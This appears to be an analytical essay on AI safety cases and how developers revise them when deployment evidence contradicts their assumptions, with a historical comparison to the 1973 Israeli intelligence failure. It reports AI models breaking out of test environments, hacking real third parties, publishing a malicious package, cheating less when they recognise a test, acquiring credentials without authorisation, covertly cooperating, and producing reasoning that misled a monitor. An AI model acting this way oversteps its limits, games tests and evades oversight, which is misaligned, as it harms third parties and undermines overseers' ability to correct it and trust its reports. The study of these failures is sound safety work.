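# Keeping AI safety cases open to revision when deployment evidence contradicts them

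## What a safety case assumes about misbehaviour

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers prepare one for a reviewer or regulator to examine before a major decision, such as whether to license a nuclear plant. Since about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have taken up the idea. One danger they have to address is misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of the people who build and use it. Nobody can test a model in every situation in which it will be used, so a case about misalignment rests partly on assumptions about when the model would misbehave and whether anyone would notice. Evidence from the model's use can later contradict those assumptions.

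Safety cases come from British industry. The nuclear sector formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers had mostly assured safety by following design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), began a research programme on safety cases for AI. By then Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in its safety framework.

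Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI field borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, but most work on AI has concentrated on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, attribute more of the difficulty to the technology. Traditional cases rely on components that behave predictably. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without telling the firms that depend on it. Each explanation implies that an AI safety case has to keep changing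 after release.

A document can be a safety case without being called one. Anthropic's policy calls for risk reports, which are published assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models. The company wrote its first, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for obligations it expected to face. Later reports are structured as numbered claims. One claim in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, is that the model cannot undermine the company's assessment of its alignment. Risk reports of this sort can go wrong in the same ways as documents labelled safety cases.

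### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to use a model as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot break out of its sandbox" (the sealed environment in which it runs code). Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as a hundred failed breakout attempts in testing. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it has to explain why failures on a test machine are relevant to the real one.

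An assumption is a statement that the safety case relies on but does not prove. In this example, the company assumes that the model tried its hardest during the tests. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it. A transcript in which the model decides to fail on purpose would be a defeater, because the hundred failures would no longer show much about what the model can do.

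Buhl and colleagues also ask for an objective and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their example, the system may have at most a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including the time period, the uses covered and the assumptions made. They place the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. They report that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

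### Four assumptions about misbehaviour

A safety case about misalignment relies mainly on four assumptions: the model lacks a dangerous ability, it would not use such an ability if it had one, testing would have shown any problem, and monitoring would catch misbehaviour during deployment.

Google DeepMind based its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the model's inability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own ends. Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. It assumes that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind tested for each on stand-in tasks and concluded that the model did not have both. Developers can make this kind of case without establishing what the model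 is inclined to do, but it holds only while the model lacks the necessary abilities. Buhl and colleagues expected that if capabilities kept growing, models would cross the danger thresholds and developers would need other arguments.

A company that can no longer claim its model is unable to cause harm has to argue that the model would not use that ability. This argument can allow for some misbehaviour while assuming that the dangerous kind is absent. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, Anthropic reported that the model would sometimes take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. The company still rated the overall risk as very low because it did not believe that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals.

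A safety case's evidence about misbehaviour comes largely from tests, which are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, puts this in doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz describes an example in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic trained an experimental version of its Opus 4.8 model to chase high scores, and on one set of coding tasks it often cheated to get them. When the researchers presented the same exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often explained in its reasoning that holding back was the behaviour being tested for. The same change of wording had no significant effect on the model before this training. The labelled test alone would therefore have understated how often the trained model cheated.

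Tests can also miss misbehaviour because it is rare. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. A model that routinely told users its code had passed checks it had never run would be pervasively misaligned, and testers would notice within hours. Zershaaneh Qureshi gives an example of context-dependent misalignment from the researcher Owain Evans's work, in which any mention of the sea triggered the misbehaviour, even in an unrelated conversation. Such a model can pass the standard safety tests because no tester would think to mention the sea.

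People disagree about how much the distinction should reassure a company. Anthropic saw no reason to expect context-dependent misbehaviour that arises by accident in training to be strategic or covert. Its main concern was that a rare trigger might coincide with a good opportunity to do damage, which it thought unlikely but possible. Mowshowitz objects that the trigger could be the model's own confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in every test and badly in deployment, where the trigger would occur every day rather than rarely.

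Monitoring is supposed to catch what testing misses. A company logs what the model does, and other AI models and some human staff check the logs for signs of misbehaviour. This assumes that the model lacks covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave deliberately without leaving evidence that its overseers would notice. A coding agent would have these capabilities if it could add a vulnerability to a security update while describing the change as a routine repair in its written reasoning and its notes to colleagues. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic broke covert capabilities down into the abilities to reason without writing thoughts out, keep a secret, and act carefully and decisively when it matters.

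The evidence that models are bad at hiding things comes mostly from evaluations, but a model that was good at hiding things might hide that skill from the evaluations too. Anthropic argues that covert skill would not arrive all at once. It considered it very unlikely that a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 could be misaligned and hide it completely without clumsier failures giving warning first. This argument is reasonable when each model is a small step up from the last, but weaker when a new model is a large step up, as Anthropic said Mythos Preview was.

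### What falls if monitoring fails

The drawing below shows a small safety case for the coding agent. Each claim rests on the claims indented beneath it. The two main branches follow the Mythos Preview report, in which Anthropic estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed.

```
The model is safe enough to use as a coding agent.
├── It is unlikely to attempt sabotage.
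│   ├── Tests would have shown a tendency to sabotage,
│   │   and they showed none.
│   └── Earlier, similar models went through months
│       of use without sabotage.
└── An attempt would probably fail.
    └── Monitoring would catch it in time.
```

If monitoring would not catch an attempt, the claim that an attempt would probably fail loses its only support. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attempt in a given year is 1 in 100 and the chance that it succeeds is 1 in 20. The yearly risk is then 1 in 2,000. Without monitoring or any other barrier, every attempt succeeds, and the yearly risk rises twentyfold to 1 in 100.

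The damage to the other branch is easier to overlook. "Months of use without sabotage" means only that nobody saw any sabotage, and how much that tells us depends on how good the monitoring was. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring would have noticed any sabotage. Leaving false alarms aside, a clean record is 1/(1 − *d*) times as likely if there was no sabotage as if there was. This ratio is 10 when *d* is 90 per cent, which makes the clean record decent evidence, but about 1.1 when *d* is 10 per cent, which makes it almost no evidence at all. So the estimate of 1 in 100 for an attempt has to rise as well, and the two increases multiply.

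Whether the test results still count as evidence depends on why monitoring failed. If monitoring covered too little of the model's activity, the results still count, but they are the only remaining support for the claim that sabotage is unlikely. If the model was able to hide what it did, it may have used the same skill to pass the tests, and then no claim in the safety case is supported. The model may still be harmless, but the developer bears the burden of proof and can no longer justify using it.

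Real risk reports have this structure. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and earlier models could not have concealed dangerous goals across so much use, and that people would have seen warning signs. It said the lack of such signs suggests that its training process tends not to produce dangerous goals. It then applied this conclusion to Mythos Preview, but gave it less weight because the new model was much more capable. Mowshowitz notes that in its August 2026 report Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

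### What a contrary finding can show

A contrary finding is an observation that is less likely if an assumption is true than if it is false. It can show that a claim is false, that the evidence for the claim was weaker than people thought, or that the case never covered the situation.

The DeepMind case includes the argument that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Only the CrowdStrike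 outage exceeds the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe financial harm, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that ordinary oversight prevents such harm.

When the evidence for a claim is inadequate, the claim may still be true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The risk could still be very low, and Anthropic could respond by providing better evidence or making a weaker claim.

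Gaps in coverage are harder to see than errors, because nothing in the document is wrong. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers the possibility that misaligned behaviour spreads between running copies of a model while they work. It found no company risk report that explicitly discussed this, apart from Anthropic's report on Mythos. If monitoring detected such a spread, none of a company's claims might have been refuted, yet the company would have no argument that the model was safe. A vague scope causes a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether "internal deployment" in the DeepMind case meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, so it would be unclear whether trouble in the Search division counted against the case.

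Buhl and colleagues foresaw that deployment would produce evidence against safety cases. They called for developers to treat the safety case as a living document, track measurements relevant to its claims, and identify in advance the conditions that would require an update, such as a new technique for getting round a model's safeguards. They did not settle the procedure for updating, and their conclusion lists "when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment" as a subject for further research. This omission matters in the DeepMind case because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful. Barrett and colleagues point out that the company was therefore working to increase the same abilities whose absence made its model safe. They recommended specifying in the case what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

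## How AI companies' assumptions met contrary evidence in 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published five assessments of the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe. It rated the risk "very low" in the first four and "low" in the fifth. Over the same ten months, its models became much more capable, and some broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. No other company has left such a full public record of how contrary evidence affected a safety case.

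Most of the failures below are Anthropic's because it publishes the most. A competitor's shorter record does not mean that its models behaved better. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with revealing alarming information in August that it had no obligation to disclose.

### Four ratings of "very low"

The pilot report of October 2025 covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman and colleagues rated the risk as very low but "not fully negligible", and relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

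- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when prompted to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

A model would need skill, concealment and a lasting motive to carry out a serious plot, so Anthropic's safety case could survive the loss of one claim as long as the others held. Anthropic already knew that Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. This did not refute the claim about motive, since a model can behave badly in one scenario without having a stable goal. The evidence in Anthropic (2025) was largely at least ten weeks old at publication, because it mostly covered the period up to August 20, when the company sent a draft to reviewers. METR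 agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, with one main disagreement.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its safety policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. The first of the pilot's three claims was an assessment of that kind. Misbehaviour already known from contrived scenarios had now appeared in use within the company. NDTV quoted the report as saying that Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and that during internal pilot use it had aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which are digital keys to other systems.

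The company-wide report of the same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also gave a rating of "very low". It first gave reasons to expect a well-behaved model: experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. It then turned to Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's behavior. From these the company concluded that its models had no dangerous coherent goals (goals a model pursues consistently across situations) and only limited context-dependent misalignment.

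By April, Anthropic no longer claimed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had limited skill. It described the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. The company also could not cite restrictions on access, because the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under consideration. Anthropic therefore relied on arguments about concealment, motive and monitoring to conclude that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

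Keeping the "very low" label was reasonable to the extent that better safeguards can offset a more capable model, and Anthropic said that its monitoring and alignment assessment had both improved since Opus 4.6. But a verbal label can hide a trend, because nobody outside the company could tell whether "higher" meant a tenth higher or ten times higher, or how much further the risk could rise before "very low" stopped being true.

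The April update also contained contrary evidence. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones. It had also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before releasing the model widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use. This counts against the assumption that testing would have shown any problem and slightly in favour of the assumption that monitoring would catch what testing missed, although nobody knows how much the monitoring also missed.

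### The break-ins of July and the British tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and, nine days later, reported three similar cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

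All three began with a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products, which is normal for tests of hacking ability.

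In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, then published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security vendor's database.

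Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. Over four runs, it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third case, an internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts, but stopped when it identified the accounts as real.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. The break-in was therefore already in the logs when Anthropic published its two February reports, but nobody at the company had noticed it. It showed that Anthropic could miss something serious in its own records for seven months, which makes any claim to have seen no sign of a problem less reassuring. It was not evidence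 of dangerous, consistent goals, which were the subject of the February argument from experience.

On August 4, UK AISI reported an incident from its own testing. It had tested several models on one hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

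Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, while the other models together misbehaved once in 79 runs. Unlike in the July cases, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. This matters for the safety case because a faulty test environment could not explain what Mythos 5 did with that access.

### The change from "very low" to "low"

Ten days after the institute's disclosure, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared. It ran to 186 pages and covered the period up to July 15. In it Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff used heavily and that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal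 tasks. (A separate part of the report revealed an eleven-month gap in the company's biological-weapons filters, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts.)

The incidents prompted Anthropic to change the rating, but not to give up any of its arguments. The company wrote that those arguments would probably still support "very low", and that it had raised the rating because of its general uncertainty. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also gives this reason. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's tests.

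It can be quite rational to raise a rating without changing the argument. Suppose that a company's arguments, if sound, put the risk at 1 in 10,000, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if the arguments had a serious flaw. If there is a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. If some embarrassing surprise persuades the company that the chance of a flaw is really 10 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 900, even though every argument reads exactly as before. (These numbers are invented, as Anthropic's ratings are not numerical.)

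Anthropic changed the conclusion of its safety case in August but put off repairing the argument. General uncertainty isn't tied to any particular claim, so the people who maintain the case can't use it to decide what to investigate, and readers can't tell what evidence would justify returning to "very low" or moving to something worse than "low".

The company also based the change on an interpretation that it soon withdrew. In July it had called the three break-ins closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It described the "misconfiguration" similarly in a letter to Congress that it later walked back.

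### Anthropic's second look

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it was analysing both sets of incidents in depth. In its first results, released on September 9, it now found two kinds of misalignment in the July cases: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

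The new conclusion depended on experiments as well as a closer reading of the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had several times responded to signs that the environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was simulated.

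In another experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the incident. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task interfered. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it.

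The other two models did somewhat better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but when researchers reran that part of the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

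Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about applying the result to real situations. It could not find a single root cause in training for the biased reasoning.

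Anthropic concluded that the incidents were serious but did not represent a new kind of misalignment. Each run involved one copy of a model pursuing the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to conceal evidence, and it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the behaviour was more severe than anything Anthropic had previously published about its models, and Anthropic had seen no sign of it in its audits before release.

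Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23, eleven weeks after the institute's disclosure and ten weeks after the new risk rating. The company confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of the 43 runs and had affected real people and organisations. It examined one of the nine transcripts in detail and the other eight more briefly. AISI published an independent report the same day. Anthropic treated the episode as a question about the model's alignment, whereas in July its first explanation had been operational.

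### Which claims the incidents touched

The August report divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. The table compares them with the nearest statements in earlier reports and with what Anthropic later learned about the incidents. The last column is an inference from the September assessment, as Anthropic did not mark the claims itself.

| Claim in August 2026 | Nearest earlier statement | Bearing of the incidents |
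|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. | Reworded. October 2025: Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. | Touched indirectly. The models hid nothing, but one model's reasoning misled a monitor in later tests. |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Reworded. April 2026: known misbehaviour does not significantly raise the risk of very harmful actions. | Touched directly. Known kinds of misbehaviour had worse consequences than before. |
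| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | Reworded. February 2026: the models have no dangerous coherent goals. | The claim stands, but part of its evidence is weaker. |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. | Reworded. February 2026: context-dependent misalignment is limited. | Touched. The tests had not covered the conditions that brought out the behaviour. |
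| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. | Restructured. April 2026: one overall judgement on monitoring and security. | Touched in part. Isolation failed, and other safeguards were off. |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. | Restructured, as for claim 5. | Not touched. |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient. | Reworded. April 2026: six pathways to harm are "sufficiently representative". | Touched. The break-ins fit none of the six well. |
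| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. | Now a separate claim. April 2026: safeguards limit deliberate corruption of training data but cannot rule it out. | Not touched. |

The contrary evidence weakened claim 2 most. Anthropic had previously described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos Preview, for example, had searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. The company had judged such behaviour undesirable but thought it added little to the risk of serious harm. In September it wrote that the later incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. The incidents count against claim 2, as Anthropic has in substance acknowledged, but they do not make it false, because the claim concerns catastrophic harm and a break-in at a security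 vendor falls far short of that.

The same behaviour could also fall under claim 4. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Those conditions brought out the worst conduct, so it was arguably context-dependent. Anthropic prefers to call it a severe instance of a known problem, which is a fair description of the type of behaviour, but its severity in this setting was unknown until July. If every such surprise counts as "known misalignment" once someone has seen a mild version of it, no failure of testing will ever count against claim 4.

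None of the transcripts showed hidden goals, which is mildly reassuring for claim 3. But that claim rests partly on the argument that Anthropic's alignment assessment would have revealed a pervasive problem, and the assessment had just missed a serious narrower one. A pervasive problem should be easier to find, so the miss weakens the claim only somewhat. Even so, the company has reason to put less weight on a clean assessment than it did in the spring.

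The evidence on claim 5 is mixed. Anthropic tested its various safeguards on the transcripts afterwards:

- Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this sort of behaviour reliably.
- The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three of the main incidents.
- The filters that restrain its coding product in automatic mode would have blocked two of the three.
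- New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

The last result also matters for claim 1, which concerns deliberate concealment. Mythos 5 may not have tried to deceive anyone, but its mistaken or self-serving account of the situation would have had the same effect on the monitor as deliberate deception. A safety case therefore needs to show more than that a model is bad at deliberate concealment to establish that monitoring will work.

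Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered the right dangers. The six pathways in the April update were mostly about a model undermining its own developer: doing poor work on safety research, sabotaging specific projects, planting backdoors in code, corrupting the training of later models, escaping with its own weights, or running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company. A model that attacks strangers to finish an exercise does not fit easily into any of them. Anthropic could reply that the list was meant to cover routes to catastrophe, and that none of the break-ins came close to one. That reply would be stronger if it were clear how tests should be classified. The claims about safeguards distinguish between internal and external use, and a test run by an outside institute with the safeguards switched off is not a typical example of either.

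Little of the rewording in the table looks like a response to the incidents. The report's coverage ended on July 15, before any of them became public, and Anthropic said that the existing arguments would probably still be sufficient. Some of the changes are still important. In October 2025 the company asserted that a model could not reliably cover its tracks. By August 2026 it said only that models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it listed was that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed. Anthropic also renamed the threat, from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. "Sabotage" suggests intent, so the break-ins fit more easily under the broader name. Anthropic had already written in April that the threat included harm a model caused as an unintended side effect.

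### METR's review of October 20

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR made some small changes to wording and method but changed none of its conclusions.

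METR questioned how Anthropic had reached its rating but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Two weeks later, METR assessed another part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

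METR's agreement with the "low" rating deserves some weight, because METR had no evident reason to be generous. But a reviewer who sees only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence in it, but can't discover evidence that the company left out or had not yet examined. The August report predated both the September assessment and the analysis of AISI's transcripts, so METR was endorsing a rating for the evidence as Anthropic had understood it in mid-August. The disagreement about method may prove more important. A weak argument for a true conclusion does no harm while models remain fairly safe, but a company that keeps using it will have no warning when the conclusion stops being true.

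METR has also agreed to independently investigate the four break-ins, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by about February 2027. It will be the first regular report that can take all of this into account.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident in July was more troubling than Anthropic's in two respects. The first was that OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, whereas Anthropic's used access that someone had left open by mistake. The second was evidence of coordination. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August on new evidence that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent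 a repeat.

Cooperation between agents matters to developers other than OpenAI. As part of its case for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that copies of the model had limited opportunity to collude. Its own incidents gave it no reason to doubt this, since each involved a single copy. But if another company's models have cooperated covertly, collusion is harder to treat as a remote possibility. A developer that updates its safety case only on its own incidents would miss this evidence.

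The incident's effect on OpenAI's own assumptions is much harder to determine, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised risk assessment in response, or a list of claims that readers could check against events, as they can with Anthropic's. It may well have changed its assessment internally. The closest thing to a common baseline is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment window closed on March 16, four months before the first of these incidents became public.

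## Military doctrines that outlasted the intelligence against them

Intelligence services have dealt with contrary evidence for much longer than AI companies have. A service tells its government what an enemy will probably do, commanders plan accordingly, and then conflicting reports arrive. After a disaster, governments often hold an inquiry and eventually open the files, so historians can see what officials believed on a given day and how they explained each conflicting report. The comparison with AI is limited because an enemy planning a surprise attack is certainly trying to deceive, whereas a misaligned model may not be.

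In both 1973 and 2023, Israel held on to an assumption until an attack disproved it. American analysts held an assumption about Iraq in 2002 and kept it until after the invasion, but in 1962 they gave up an assumption about Cuba in less than four weeks.

### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973. Israeli Military Intelligence had been confident that they would not, because of an assumption that became known as "the Concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, the assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. In practice, Israel was watching for Egypt to acquire long-range aircraft and missiles.

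This made sense if Egypt meant to reconquer the whole Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. But according to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), President Anwar Sadat had realised that Egypt could not win such a war and had settled on a limited goal that his army could reach. The Concept therefore depended on an unstated assumption about what Egypt wanted, which nobody could check by counting aircraft. The visible condition was also changing, since in August the Soviet Union supplied Egypt with Scud missiles that could reach Tel Aviv.

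Earlier that year, events had seemed to confirm the Concept. Warnings pointed to an Egyptian attack in May, but Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, told the government on April 24 that the likelihood was "very small" (Shalom, 2024). David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less sure and ordered a costly alert. Egypt did not attack, which made Zeira look right and another alert harder to justify. This was weaker evidence for the Concept than it seemed, because Egypt might have planned an attack and postponed it. When Egypt's exercise ended in May, many of its artillery units and much of its Suez Canal bridging equipment stayed near the front.

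Brookings' *Enigma the anatomy of Israel's intelligence failure almost 45 years ago* recounts that in late September, King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her that Syrian forces were in position to attack. The Concept made this warning easy to discount because it held that Syria would wait for Egypt, and Egypt would wait for its aircraft.

By the start of October, the armies facing Israel were larger than ever before. Military Intelligence decided that the Syrians had deployed for defence and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise, as they had in previous years. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, thought the exercise was a disguise for an all-out assault (Jones and Pinfold, 2025, *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*). On October 1 and 3 he gave his superior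 documents on Egypt's preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. His superior did not circulate them.

The Soviet Union then began to evacuate the families of its personnel from Egypt and Syria. An exercise could not explain this, but a quarrel between Moscow and its allies or a Soviet fear that Israel was about to strike might have. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* reports that the commission's chairman later faulted Zeira for not fully disclosing the intelligence about the evacuation. On October 5, Military Intelligence circulated a long list of warning signs but still rated war as a "low probability". By then, five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Israel's leaders did not know this because they received only the agreed estimate.

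Some of those leaders were uneasy anyway. The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment* explains that Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, accepted Zeira's estimate because they trusted the "special means", taps on Arab communication lines that would give warning of an attack. The taps could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). But one of the devices had fallen into Egyptian hands a few months before the war, and Military Intelligence was afraid of losing the rest. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that from June onwards it switched them on only for a test of a few hours every few weeks, and that only Zeira could authorise their use. In the last week before the war, his chief analyst asked him several times a day to switch them on, and he refused each time, according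 to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

The historian Uri Bar-Joseph believes that Zeira told Dayan and Elazar the devices were on. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, questions whether Zeira deliberately misled them. Whoever was at fault, the silence of devices that were switched off reassured both leaders. Such silence, like a model's clean record, is evidence of safety only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected a threat, and these devices could not have detected one.

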